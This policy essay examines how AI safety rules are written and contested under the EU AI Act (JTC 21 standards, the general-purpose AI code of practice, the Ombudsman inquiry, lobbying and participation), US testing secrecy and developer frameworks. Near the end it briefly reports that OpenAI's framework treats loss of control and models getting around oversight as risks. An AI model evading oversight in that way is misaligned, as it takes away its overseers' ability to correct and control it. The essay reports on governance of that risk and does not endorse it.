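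Anyone can now use this ruling to request access to EN 18286, the one harmonised standard under the AI Act. It is much less clear whether the ruling helps people who want to see how a committee is writing the next standard. By the time the Commission cites a standard, the committee has already made its choices, so critics can only ask it to start again.

In May 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, asked the European Commission for the affiliations of the experts on JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC. It also requested the agendas and minutes of the working group responsible for standards including the one on risk management. The Commission answered in August that its digital department did not receive agendas and minutes directly and held no documents showing the experts' affiliations.

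The European Commission later explained that five officials in the unit supervising the Act could log in to the committee's folders, on a platform that belongs to CEN and ISO. The platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. Officials can follow the committee's work, but the Commission treats the papers as CEN-CENELEC's own, so the public cannot obtain them by request.

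### The Ombudsman's inquiry

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. It wanted standards committees to follow rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would name their clients, and the public could read minutes and working documents.

Anjinho, the Ombudsman, opened an inquiry that September. She sent the Commission a list of questions and asked to inspect its documents. The Commission had earlier said that it was not responsible for the technical content of standards. One of her questions was how this fitted with *James Elliott*, in which the Court had relied on the Commission's "detailed monitoring" of the standards bodies.

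The Commission replied in February 2026 that it had a duty to monitor the work and check the final text, but no power to interfere with the technical content. It described several controls, including a requirement that CEN and CENELEC report on the AI standards every six months, covering among other things how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission had also moved its citations of harmonised standards to the part of the *Official Journal* reserved for legislation.

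The Commission and the European Ombudsman disagreed most clearly about access to documents. The Commission argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the Court's 2024 ruling does not cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. It added that it had to refuse requests for these documents because disclosure would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. The Ombudsman, Anjinho, answered in a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

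Anjinho's reading is the more careful one, because the Court ruled on a request for finished standards. The Commission's commercial argument is also much stronger for drafts than for the other papers. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, so a free draft that closely resembled the final text could reduce their sales, but a list of meeting attendees probably would not.

A better argument for secrecy is that experts may speak less freely if outsiders can find out what they said. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct already forbids participants from revealing who said what without consent, unless it is in the official minutes. This argument would justify leaving names out of the record of a discussion, but not hiding who is on the committee or which clients a consultant works for.

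Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked for a meeting about whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from the standards bodies. She closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to her office, she also credited the Commission with trying to involve more of civil society. But she stressed that transparency matters in every procedure that produces measures with a key role in EU law, and she suggested ways the Commission could encourage it. On 27 November, her office publicised her request that the Commission make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

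The result is modest for fourteen months' work. The Ombudsman can investigate the Commission and make recommendations but cannot give it orders, and CEN and CENELEC are outside her remit. Her office's other recent AI case, an inquiry into general-purpose models and energy use, also closed with encouragement to the Commission (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

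Still, the inquiry forced the Commission to explain itself in writing. Outsiders now know how many officials follow the committee, what criteria they apply and which documents the Commission thinks it must withhold. Campaigners can use those answers when they argue about the new standardisation law, which would meet one of the complainant's main demands by requiring standards bodies to list everyone who takes part.

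### Secret rules in the United States

In early November 2026, the news site The Information reported that the Trump administration was refusing to disclose information about its framework for examining frontier models before release (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outsiders therefore don't know what the rules are and cannot tell whether officials are applying them consistently. By contrast, a European company without an expert on a standards committee cannot watch the committee at work, but it can read the standard before anyone judges its product by it.

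The government has good reason to hide its test questions, because a developer could train its model to pass them. But it could publish the basic rules without revealing the questions. These rules include which models the framework covers, how long a review may take, who makes the decision and whether a developer can contest it.

Americans have several ways to challenge official secrecy. Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if an agency refuses, but the law exempts classified information and trade secrets, and a lawsuit can easily last longer than the 30 days the government may spend examining a model. Congress can demand documents and question officials, but only if a committee is willing.

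American courts can normally strike down an agency's rule if the agency skipped public consultation or acted arbitrarily. A developer that agrees to a voluntary review has no such rule to challenge. It could object to the pressure behind the review, but export controls, which the government used against Anthropic in June 2026, are hard to challenge in court. Congress exempted decisions under the main export control statute from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company could still argue that the government violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but that is much harder than showing that a decision was unreasonable. It would also be suing officials whose cooperation it needs for its next release.

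### Challenging a consortium

People who object to a consortium's specification have even fewer public procedures for challenging it. Members can vote against it under the group's own rules, and if the group submits the text to ISO and IEC, national bodies can reject it. Anyone else has to show that the consortium broke a law.

Competition law is the most promising way for a rival company to challenge a standards body's rules. In 1980, American makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, wanted to stop the National Electrical Code from approving plastic conduit. They paid for about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by four votes. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the US Supreme Court refused to exempt the steel makers'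 conduct from competition law. The association was a consensus body with open membership, so the case also shows that openness does not prevent a well-funded group from buying a result.

The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors give consortia a reason to be open. Under them, a standard is normally lawful if every competitor in the market can take part in setting it, the procedure is transparent, companies remain free to ignore the standard, and anyone can obtain it on fair terms. Appia could more easily meet these conditions if it published its voting rules. The developers' proposed limit on model capabilities would be harder to reconcile with them.

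But competition law protects markets, so it would do little about a specification that all the companies liked but that was too weak to protect the public. An injured person might sue whoever wrote it for negligence, and this has occasionally worked. In 1996 New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the American Association of Blood Banks, which had not told its members to use a test that might have kept HIV-infected blood from a patient in 1984. Other American courts have often refused to hold organizations that write standards responsible for other companies' products.

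A borrower wrongly rejected by a certified lending tool would therefore do better to sue the bank. If she wins, the bank may ask the consortium for a better test. This kind of correction is slow, and it depends on someone suffering a harm they can detect and prove.

### Who can correct a bad rule

Parliaments can correct any of these rules by passing a new law, but they have few ways to correct a single clause. The European Parliament or a member state can lodge a formal objection to a harmonised standard if it thinks the standard does not fully meet the legal requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation in the EU's Official Journal. Germany used a similar procedure for building products because it thought the standards for wood flooring and sports floors did not deal adequately with harmful emissions. The Commission did not go as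 far as Germany wanted, and the EU courts rejected Germany's challenge.

For common specifications, the Parliament or the Council can tell the Commission that a draft exceeds its powers. The Commission must then review the draft but may keep it. Under both procedures, an elected body can object, but the Commission decides what to do. National parliaments have more control over AI institutes, whose guidance their governments can rewrite or withdraw. A British court can intervene if official guidance encourages people to break the law, but it will not usually assess the quality of a testing method.

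Advisory bodies have even less authority, although they may notice a problem first. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, who can alert the AI Office when a general-purpose model appears to pose a serious risk. An alert could lead the Commission to investigate the model and might expose a weakness in the code of practice, but the panel cannot change the code.

In all the European routes, companies have better access to review than the people the rules are meant to protect. A company can contest a fine or refuse to sign a code, but someone who thinks a rule is too weak usually has to persuade a government, the Parliament or the Commission to act.

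| Route | Who can stop a bad text before it takes effect | Who can correct it afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standards | National bodies by vote; the Commission by refusing to cite the standard | The Commission, after a formal objection by the Parliament or a member state; courts can interpret the standard | The public cannot follow the drafting or lodge a formal objection |
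| Expert-chaired codes | The Commission, after consulting the AI Board | The AI Office by starting a revision; EU courts if a company contests a fine | No direct appeal for people who think the code too weak |
| Common specifications | Member-state representatives by vote | The Commission by amendment; EU courts by annulment | The Parliament can object but cannot block the text |
| AI institutes' guidance | The institute, often after public comment | The institute, ministers or legislators | Courts seldom have grounds to examine the advice |
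| US access framework | Officials | The administration; Congress by legislation; courts within narrow limits | Outsiders cannot read the rules |
| Developer and consortium specifications | The company, or the consortium's members by vote; national bodies if the text goes to ISO and IEC | The same companies; courts in competition or negligence cases | People outside the group have no vote and must prove that someone broke the law |

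## Who takes part, and who has influence

People who find a safety rule too weak can do little about it once it applies, so their best chance is to change the draft. Most routes let outsiders take part in some way. Counting them is a reasonable first step in judging their influence, but it isn't enough, because someone can attend every committee meeting without changing the text.

### The members of JTC 21

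CEN and CENELEC do not publish the names of the experts on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory compiled its own list for *Bias baked in*. It searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, then added others whose involvement was clear from colleagues' posts or conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies, together 55 per cent. Another 23 (16 per cent) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9 per cent) from civil society.

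More than half of the company representatives worked for European firms and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European firms had a single representative, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

The list is incomplete. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved. If there were exactly 200, the researchers missed 57 of them. Companies and consultancies would then have 39 per cent of the places if they employed none of the missing experts, and 68 per cent if they employed them all. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has much more reason than a civil servant to advertise a place on JTC 21, though the researchers saw no reason to think that some kinds of member were more likely than others to mention the committee online. The researchers also could not confirm every membership or find out which clients the consultants worked for.

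National committees decide how each country votes, and a few publish their membership. Industry held more than half the seats on the French, British and Dutch committees. Only two of the 89 British members came from civil society. These figures are more reliable than the ones from LinkedIn, but membership may not reflect influence, since one national official said that only about twenty people on a committee really follow the work and at most five write the text.

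The Commission accepts that industry has a majority on JTC 21 and regards this as normal for highly technical standards. It adds that civil society clearly has more experts on JTC 21 than in standards work for other safety laws. That may well be true, but civil society has few experts in that other work.

### The participants in the code

The code of practice for general-purpose models had nearly 1,000 participants, but accounts differ on how many came from industry and civil society. *Democracy and Electoral Processes*, a statement from the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), puts civil society at 11 per cent and industry at nearly half. In CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, written while the chairs were working on the third draft, Laura Caroli puts industry at roughly 20 per cent and says that civil society and independent experts substantially outnumbered it. Neither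 source explains how it counted participants.

Part of the gap may come from how copyright holders are classified. Caroli counts their organisations as civil society, but a publishers' association could just as well count as industry. Suppose 200 of 1,000 participants worked for technology companies and 270 for publishers, broadcasters and their associations. Industry's share would be 20 per cent without the copyright holders and 47 per cent with them.

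| Group counted | Industry | Civil society | How firm the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 people linked to JTC 21 | 55%, including consultants | 9% | From online profiles; at least 57 experts missing |
| French national committee | More than half | 4% | From a published list |
| British national committee | More than half | 2% | From a published list |
| Code participants, according to EPD | Nearly half | 11% | No method given |
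| Code participants, according to CSIS | About 20% | No separate figure | No method given; copyright holders count as civil society |

"Civil society" also covers groups that want different things. Caroli distinguishes organisations worried about catastrophic risks from those concerned with privacy and other fundamental rights. Including one kind of organisation does not mean the other is represented.

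Most of the thousand participants probably left no written comment on any given draft. A researcher's request for documents, posted on AsktheEU, a website for such requests, lists about 354 feedback forms on the first draft, 229 general forms on the second and 158 on the third. Some of the fall may be because the later drafts had separate forms for individual working groups.

*Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the campaign group LobbyControl, reports that fifteen American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' separate workshops. The European Commission held the discussions under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. Other participants told the investigators they never received the promised minutes.

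Google disagreed, complaining to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. But the AI Act gives developers the stronger position. As MediaLaws shows, Article 56 allows the AI Office to invite developers to help draw up a code, while civil society "may support the process". Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain called the arrangement a possible compromise, because the AI Office included civil society without having to and gave developers direct access.

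### Admission to consortia and government institutes

Industry groups can choose their members. The Frontier Model Forum admits only frontier developers, so a hospital that uses the models or a patients' group cannot join. Appia is open to a wider range of members, but its launch announcement left out what a seat would cost and whether it came with a vote.

Government institutes usually ask for public comments instead of recruiting members. Anyone can comment on a NIST draft, but organisations must meet conditions to work with the agency more closely. More than 200 organisations joined the AI safety research consortium that NIST opened in February 2024, and each had to sign a research agreement. The international network of institutes admits governments, not companies or charities.

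Taking part in an open comment period requires few resources, and a small group can comment on only the draft it cares about. But the institute alone decides what to do with the comments. A developer that lets the institute test an unreleased model has regular contact with the institute's staff, so it has many more chances to explain why a recommendation would be expensive.

### How ninety people can lose to ten

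In a hypothetical working group of 300 people, 90 members from charities, unions and universities want to require developers to test their models for discrimination. Ten members, two from each of five large developers, want to make the tests optional. The rest have no strong view. If the group divided a two-hour meeting equally, each person would have 24 seconds to speak. The supporters would have 36 minutes in total, and the opponents would have four.

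The five developers then join 25 others in a two-hour workshop with the chairs, where each company gets four minutes. This brings the developers' total to 24 minutes and reduces the supporters' lead, with 36 minutes, from 9:1 to 3:2.

The chairs must also consider what would happen if either side left. They would still have a code without the ninety supporters. But if the five developers make most of the models that people use and refuse to sign, the tests will protect hardly anyone. Even chairs who want the tests might therefore make them optional to keep the developers' signatures.

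Participants in the real working groups had less freedom to speak than this. They submitted questions beforehand through an online tool and voted for their favourites, and the AI Office normally took the top ten. They could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. The vote gave large groups some advantage, but participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that the organisers sometimes sidestepped controversial questions.

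The chairs carried on after Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, withdrew, and again after Meta announced in February 2025 that it would not sign the code. One company's refusal was not enough to stop the code, but the chairs could hardly have ignored a joint refusal by several developers.

In a standards committee, one company can also look like a broad coalition. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries expressed very similar opinions and all turned out to have the same line manager. In a meeting of twenty, seven people from one company would be the largest group if the other thirteen split about evenly among three options.

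The side with more participants does not always win. A Microsoft employee edited ISO/IEC 42001, the management standard that deals with the wrong kind of risk for the AI Act, and was also responsible for the subject on JTC 21. An expert who sat on both the international and the European committee said that large American companies pushed hard for the standard to be used in Europe. JTC 21 went through it line by line and departed from it where the Act required. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year, but critics of the standard largely got their way. The wording of the Act supported them, and everyone knew that the Commission would check the result against it.

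### The charge of privileged access

Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a more serious accusation in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June, ten days before the final text. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading American companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the code. Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights. Oueslati works on European AI policy at The Future Society, a non-profit.

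Everyone knew about the workshops for developers, but the chairs published nothing between the third draft in March and the final text in July. If only a few companies saw private drafts from those months, they could object to wording that the other participants did not know existed.

Nemitz and Oueslati also argued that some Commission officials had come to measure the code's success by how many large companies signed it. A company could then win concessions by threatening not to sign, whatever the merits of its objections.

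They gave no dates for the meetings and did not produce a private draft, so outsiders cannot check the central claim. Other accounts give it some support. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a paper for the European Policy Centre, reports that working-group experts noticed a distinct lack of transparency in the last months, from around the third draft. In its statement *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human-rights organisation WITNESS also complains of a closed process with industry. These accounts are good evidence that the drafting became less open, but they do not establish who saw which text.

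Neither the European Commission nor the chairs seem to have answered the charge directly. The Commission had earlier justified the separate workshops by calling developers the code's "main addressees". In a closing statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs responsible for that chapter said they had used feedback from developers, civil society and independent experts, and mentioned difficult trade-offs and legal constraints. Their statement neither confirms nor denies that some companies saw the text first.

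Chairs have good reasons to listen closely to the companies and show them clauses, but these reasons don't justify hiding the clauses from everyone else. Caroli warned that a code written "against" industry would have no legitimacy and serve no purpose, since companies could decline to follow it. Chairs also need to know whether engineers can carry out a measure.

The campaign groups also complained about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024, while working on the code. The think tank CEPS, another contractor, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its corporate members. Participants said that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters, and this could influence which comments a busy chair noticed. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators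 that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, and nobody has shown that the consultants favoured their clients. The groups prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, June 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

### Two provisions in four versions

The published drafts show what changed, though not always why. The code's treatment of discrimination and whistleblowers changed considerably between November 2024 and July 2025.

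| Version | Discrimination | Whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | One of six risks that companies must treat as systemic | A separate measure on protection |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still on the main list, with new exclusions | A separate commitment on protection |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a list of risks "for potential consideration" | Protection still in the text |
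| Final text, July 2025 | No lower tier; fundamental rights appear in general terms | No separate commitment |

The discrimination clause in the code of practice for general-purpose AI originally covered "large-scale illegal discrimination". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights organisation, asked the chairs to drop the words "large-scale" and "illegal" because it feared that companies would otherwise neglect discrimination against small minorities (CDT, 2024). The chairs kept both words in the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and excluded intentional misuse of a model.

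The second draft also added a category of "additional risks for consideration", including invasions of privacy. Critics objected that this made serious harms optional. However, the European Commission's first draft had said only that companies "may identify" risks beyond the main list. The second draft committed companies to considering the additional risks, so its wording was slightly stricter about privacy.

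Google and Microsoft then sent EU governments confidential papers arguing, in identical words, that discrimination belonged among the optional risks. The chairs moved it there in the third draft. Under that draft, companies had to examine discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The sequence looks like successful lobbying and may have been, but the chairs also had a legal reason. The AI Act limits systemic risks to those specific to the most capable models. A recruitment tool can discriminate even if it uses an old, weak model, so a lawyer could reasonably conclude that the definition excludes discrimination. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) disputes this reading, citing a recital that mentions bias and discrimination among the risks identified by international work.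 Both readings have some basis in the text, and the one that excludes discrimination would have made the companies' papers more persuasive.

Civil society groups later regained some influence. In a joint letter, CDT (2025) and other groups objected that the third draft mentioned fundamental rights only for information. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament also expressed "great concern" to the Commission. According to Torchio and Goodger, the final text dropped the two tiers and required companies to analyse systematically whether other risks, such as harm to mental health, were systemic. Torchio and Goodger still wanted the AI Office to add discrimination in a future revision.

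The whistleblower commitment disappeared between the third draft and the final text, during the months when Nemitz and Oueslati alleged privileged access. The published excerpts from the companies' lobby papers do not include a request to remove it. The chairs apparently still supported the idea, because in their closing statement they called whistleblower protection a gap in EU law and asked the AI Office to set up a channel for anonymous reports. They may have decided that a voluntary code was the wrong place for such rights, or companies may have pressed them to drop the commitment. The final text includes a measure to promote a healthy risk culture and leaves companies' duties under the EU's whistleblower directive in place.

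The chairs made concessions to industry, but they also made some rules stricter. In the second draft they told companies to reassess their safety frameworks every six months, up from every year in the first draft, and in the final text they kept requirements for public transparency. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports complaints about the code from both industry and civil society. These complaints do not show that the code was balanced, since each side had a reason to complain whatever the chairs did.

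A better test would compare all the requests with all the changes. If Google asked for thirty changes and got five, while a charity asked for six and got one, their success rates would be the same. Outsiders could not easily make this comparison, because the AI Office promised in its *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) to keep responses confidential. When the researcher on AsktheEU requested the feedback forms in December 2025, the Commission took two months to propose a limit of 15 documents, which he said was far too few for his research.

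### The cost of taking part

*Innovation or irrelevance*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinationals, reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million in 2025 to influence EU technology rules. That would pay for 350 full-time staff at €100,000 each. The companies spread the money over many laws, but a charity with one person working on AI must also divide that person's time among many laws.

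Taking part in standards committees is particularly expensive for newcomers. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and national bodies charge membership fees. A company with offices in several countries can join several national bodies, which costs it little compared with the value of a favourable standard. One expert from a non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to the documents, while some industry experts in the same meetings had worked on standards for twenty years.

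Taking part in drafting the code cost much less, but the timetable was difficult for small groups. Participants sometimes had to apply for a speaking slot before seeing the document under discussion, and the third draft arrived nearly a month late and without notice.

Poorer countries face an additional problem, because the rules for the most capable models mostly come from places where their citizens have no vote. A civil-society group in Nairobi could not join the code's plenary unless it had a presence in the EU, although an academic from the same city could apply. The AI Office also invited public bodies from around the world as observers. Kenya is the only African member of the network of AI institutes. At ISO, a national standards body from any member country can join the AI committee, but it has to find experts who can spend years on the work. ISO pays for some travel and pairs less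 experienced national bodies with established ones, which helps countries attend, but a country without an AI industry still has few experts to recruit.

### Funded seats and other remedies

The four EU-funded organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment can comment and argue in European standards committees but cannot vote. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC, the workers' organisation, said that attending the meetings and collecting everybody's feedback was a full-time job.

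The scheme also applies only to European standardisation. ISO and IEC do not automatically admit the four funded organisations to their committees, yet more than a third of the standards that JTC 21 was developing were very similar to ISO and IEC documents. The organisations could therefore miss the discussions in which experts settled much of the text. Even if they were admitted, they would need roughly twice the staff to follow both the European and the international work.

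ETUC also helps produce the newsletter on inclusiveness in AI standardisation, from which outsiders can learn where each draft stands and which groups need contributors. This is a useful and inexpensive way to widen participation. For example, an academic who knows how to test a dataset for bias can find out that a drafting group needs help before the text is finished. The newsletter doesn't provide a travel budget or a vote, but in a working group that is short of expertise, contributing a well-written paragraph may have more influence than voting.

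For the code, the main remedy was a separate workshop for civil society with the chairs, but it came too late. Civil society had long asked for one and got it only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told participants that only minor changes were still possible. The AI Office could have held the workshop before the first draft at no extra cost.

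Two other changes would take little effort. Standards committees could require everyone who speaks to name their employer and, if they are consultants, the client paying them. A chair would then know when seven delegates represent one company. The AI Office could promise that whenever it shows a draft to a company, it will send that draft to all the other participants on the same day.

More funding would still be needed, because openness is of little use to people who have no time to read the documents. Paying for one more full-time AI expert at each of the four EU-funded organisations would cost about €400,000 a year, again assuming €100,000 per person. That is a little over 1 per cent of what the five technology companies spent on lobbying.

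## What each route has delivered

Someone who lost an argument over the wording of a safety rule may still accept the rule if it arrives in time and works. Supporters of expert-written codes, AI institutes and consortia say that writers who don't need everyone's agreement finish sooner and produce a text that is no worse. The dates support the claim about speed, though less strongly than they first appear to. The claim about quality is much harder to check.

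### How long each text took

The Linux Foundation announced Appia, which takes the consortium route, only in June 2026, so it is too early to assess what it has delivered. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an older group with the same legal host. Adobe, Microsoft and others founded it to write a format for recording where an image or video came from.

| Text | Start | Usable text | Months | Intended users | Legal benefit |
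|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code of practice for general-purpose models | AI Act in force, August 2024 | July 2025 | 11 | Model providers; the longest chapter is for only a few of them | Evidence of compliance |
| EN 18286, on quality management | Commission's request, May 2023 | October 2026 | 41 | Providers of every kind of high-risk system | Presumption of conformity |
| NIST's risk management framework | Act of Congress, January 2021 | January 2023 | 24 | Any organisation that builds or uses AI | None by itself |
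| AI institutes' guidance on automated evaluation | Founding of their network, November 2024 | July 2026 | 20 | Outside evaluators | None by itself |
| C2PA's first specification | Founding of the group, February 2021 | January 2022 | 11 | Makers of cameras, software and websites | None by itself |

The code took two and a half years less than the standard, but much of that gap arose because the Commission requested standards before the AI Act was final. Counting from the Act's publication in the *Official Journal* in July 2024, the code took 12 months and the standard 27.

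Most of the remaining gap opened after the drafting. The working group for EN 18286 agreed on its text in October 2025, three months after the chairs finished the code. The standard then spent a year in public enquiry, revision, national approval and the Commission's assessment, while the Commission and the AI Board assessed the code in three weeks. The code was therefore faster mainly because it skipped the stages in which outsiders can force a change. This comparison makes the committee look slightly faster than it was, because its experts had started work before the Act was final.

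Dropping consensus does not guarantee speed either. NIST needed nobody's approval for its framework and still took two years. Even the code missed its original date of 2 May 2025 (Jackson, 2025, *Europe's General-Purpose AI Rulebook*). The institutes' guidance took 20 months if counted from the founding of their network, but only seven if counted from the San Diego meeting that produced a preliminary consensus.

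The texts also differ in scope and in how easily compliance can be tested. EN 18286 has to suit many kinds of product and support a presumption of conformity, while the code's safety chapter addresses only a handful of similar companies. C2PA's specification describes how to attach a signed record to a file. A programmer can quickly check whether the signature works, but no comparable test exists for a promise to keep a model under control.

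### A commitment that needed explaining

The chairs left some questions open, and the Commission is still working on them. In October 2026 it published a study of Commitment 8, which covers who at a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Measure 8.1 requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the controls work. The other two measures require the company to give whoever holds these responsibilities enough staff, money, information and computing power, and to promote a healthy risk culture.

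If the head of a product team wants to release a model and the head of safety has doubts, the company must already know which of them owns the risk and who checks their work. A small developer may also wonder whether one executive can hold two of the roles.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies Measure 8.1 as the part of Commitment 8 that most needs clarification. The study examines the measure's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a detailed checklist for companies.

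The checklist appeared 15 months after the code and 27 months after the Act, in the same month as the citation of EN 18286. For a company that needed the checklist, the code was usable no earlier than the standard. It would be too harsh to judge the whole code by this, because the study covers one of twelve commitments and companies could start work without the checklist. Needing a checklist also doesn't make the code a bad one, since lawyers write commentaries on good statutes too. But banks and nuclear operators settled long ago how to divide responsibility for risk. If companies need a checklist even for this subject, they will probably need more help with the measures on testing for new dangers.

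Nobody can yet say whether the consensus committee did better. EN 18286 also covers how a company organises itself, but most companies will not have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements until December 2027.

### The internet's informal standards

People who think formal committees are too slow often point to the history of the internet. In the late 1970s ISO began work on Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a complete set of rules for connecting computers of different makes. Computer companies, telephone monopolies and national standards bodies all had a say. ISO published the general plan in 1984, and the detailed protocols took years longer.

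Meanwhile, researchers funded by the US Defense Department had developed TCP/IP, the protocols that still carry internet traffic. Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn published its basic design in 1974, and the department's research network switched to it on 1 January 1983. Many universities got TCP/IP with a popular version of the Unix operating system. Governments nevertheless backed OSI, and from 1990 American agencies had to ask for it when buying network equipment. Most users stayed with the protocols they already had, and in 1995 the US government dropped the requirement.

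The case shows that a working specification can defeat one with better formal credentials, even when the state supports the loser. But it is weak evidence for writing AI safety rules without consensus. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has maintained TCP/IP since the 1980s, still seeks agreement, deciding by "rough consensus" among anyone who wants to take part rather than by national votes. TCP/IP also had public funding and a head start. It is a single case, remembered because it succeeded, and many informal specifications from the same years have vanished.

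*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank et al., 2025) uses internet architecture as a case study in making systems work together. Safety also differs from networking in how quickly people notice faults. If two computers cannot exchange a message, their owners notice at once and fix the protocol or abandon it, but a weak safety test can give clean results for years until an accident exposes it.

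TCP/IP, which was developed informally, won more users than OSI, but security was its weak point. The original protocols neither encrypted messages nor checked who had sent them, and engineers have been adding protection ever since. One important addition, X.509, came from OSI's slow committees. It is the format of the certificates that let a browser check a website's identity.

### Who signed the code

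Euronews (2025) counted 26 companies among the code's first signatories on 1 August 2025. The European Commission now lists 21, plus xAI, which signed only one chapter, and does not explain the lower number.

| Position | Companies | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and 15 others | That they keep its commitments |
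| Signed only the safety chapter | xAI | Compliance on transparency and copyright by other means |
| Refused | Meta | Compliance with the Act by other means |
| Absent from the list | Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek | The same as Meta, for any models they offer in the EU |

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures going "far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). Martin Ebers had made a similar argument about the third draft. xAI described the parts it rejected as "overreach", TechInformed reported. No Chinese company appeared on the list.

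Some companies signed without much enthusiasm. Google's Kent Walker committed the company to the code but warned that it risked slowing AI in Europe. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) suggests that many companies signed to avoid the risk of non-compliance or damage to their reputations. If so, the number of signatures measures the Act's force better than it measures the code's merits.

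Companies could sign the code before they fully complied with it. In the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office accepted that signatories might need time to carry out all the measures, such as those on cybersecurity. Refusing to sign also had few consequences at first, because the Commission could not fine any model provider until August 2026. Meta, which refused to sign, lost some goodwill and faced the prospect of more questions, but it could still sell its models in Europe.

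### One document for two laws

OpenAI, a signatory to the European code, responded with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is both its safety framework under California's SB 53 and the public summary of the framework that the code requires. Using one text for both saves the company work and lets regulators on two continents check the same promises.

OpenAI's framework covers the same four kinds of risk that the code requires its signatories to examine: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. Its definition of severe harm gives the example of a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, figures that come from the Californian law. That law also counts serious injuries, which the example omits, although the definition leaves room for other harms.

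OpenAI describes three tiers of capability for most of the risks. A model reaches the top tier for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. A tester could check much of that, but OpenAI decides how many systems count as "many". The company runs tests before release and gets further evidence from experts and outside evaluators. It then makes "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model without further safeguards.

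The inclusion of harmful manipulation is the clearest sign that the code affected what OpenAI wrote. In April 2025 OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its own Preparedness Framework, which it still uses alongside the new document. The new document, written for regulators, includes manipulation again. But OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory", sets no tiers for it, and prefers to monitor for manipulation after release rather than test for it beforehand.

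Most of the tiers for loss of control are exploratory too. The framework covers OpenAI's internal-only models "in some cases", for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. It is sensible to admit these limits in a new field, but they leave an inspector with little to enforce in the areas where the law is newest.

The framework also draws on ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's risk management framework, advice from the Frontier Model Forum and an early proposal from METR, an independent evaluator. OpenAI follows several older ISO standards for information security. Companies evidently combine the routes rather than choose among them. If OpenAI were found to have become safer, it would therefore be hard to credit any one route. The document also describes only what OpenAI intends to do.

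### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, and a more detailed regulation took effect eight days later. The regulation, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces in *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, sets out how companies must give the Commission access to a model, how the Commission appoints independent experts, and how a company can defend itself before the Commission imposes a fine.

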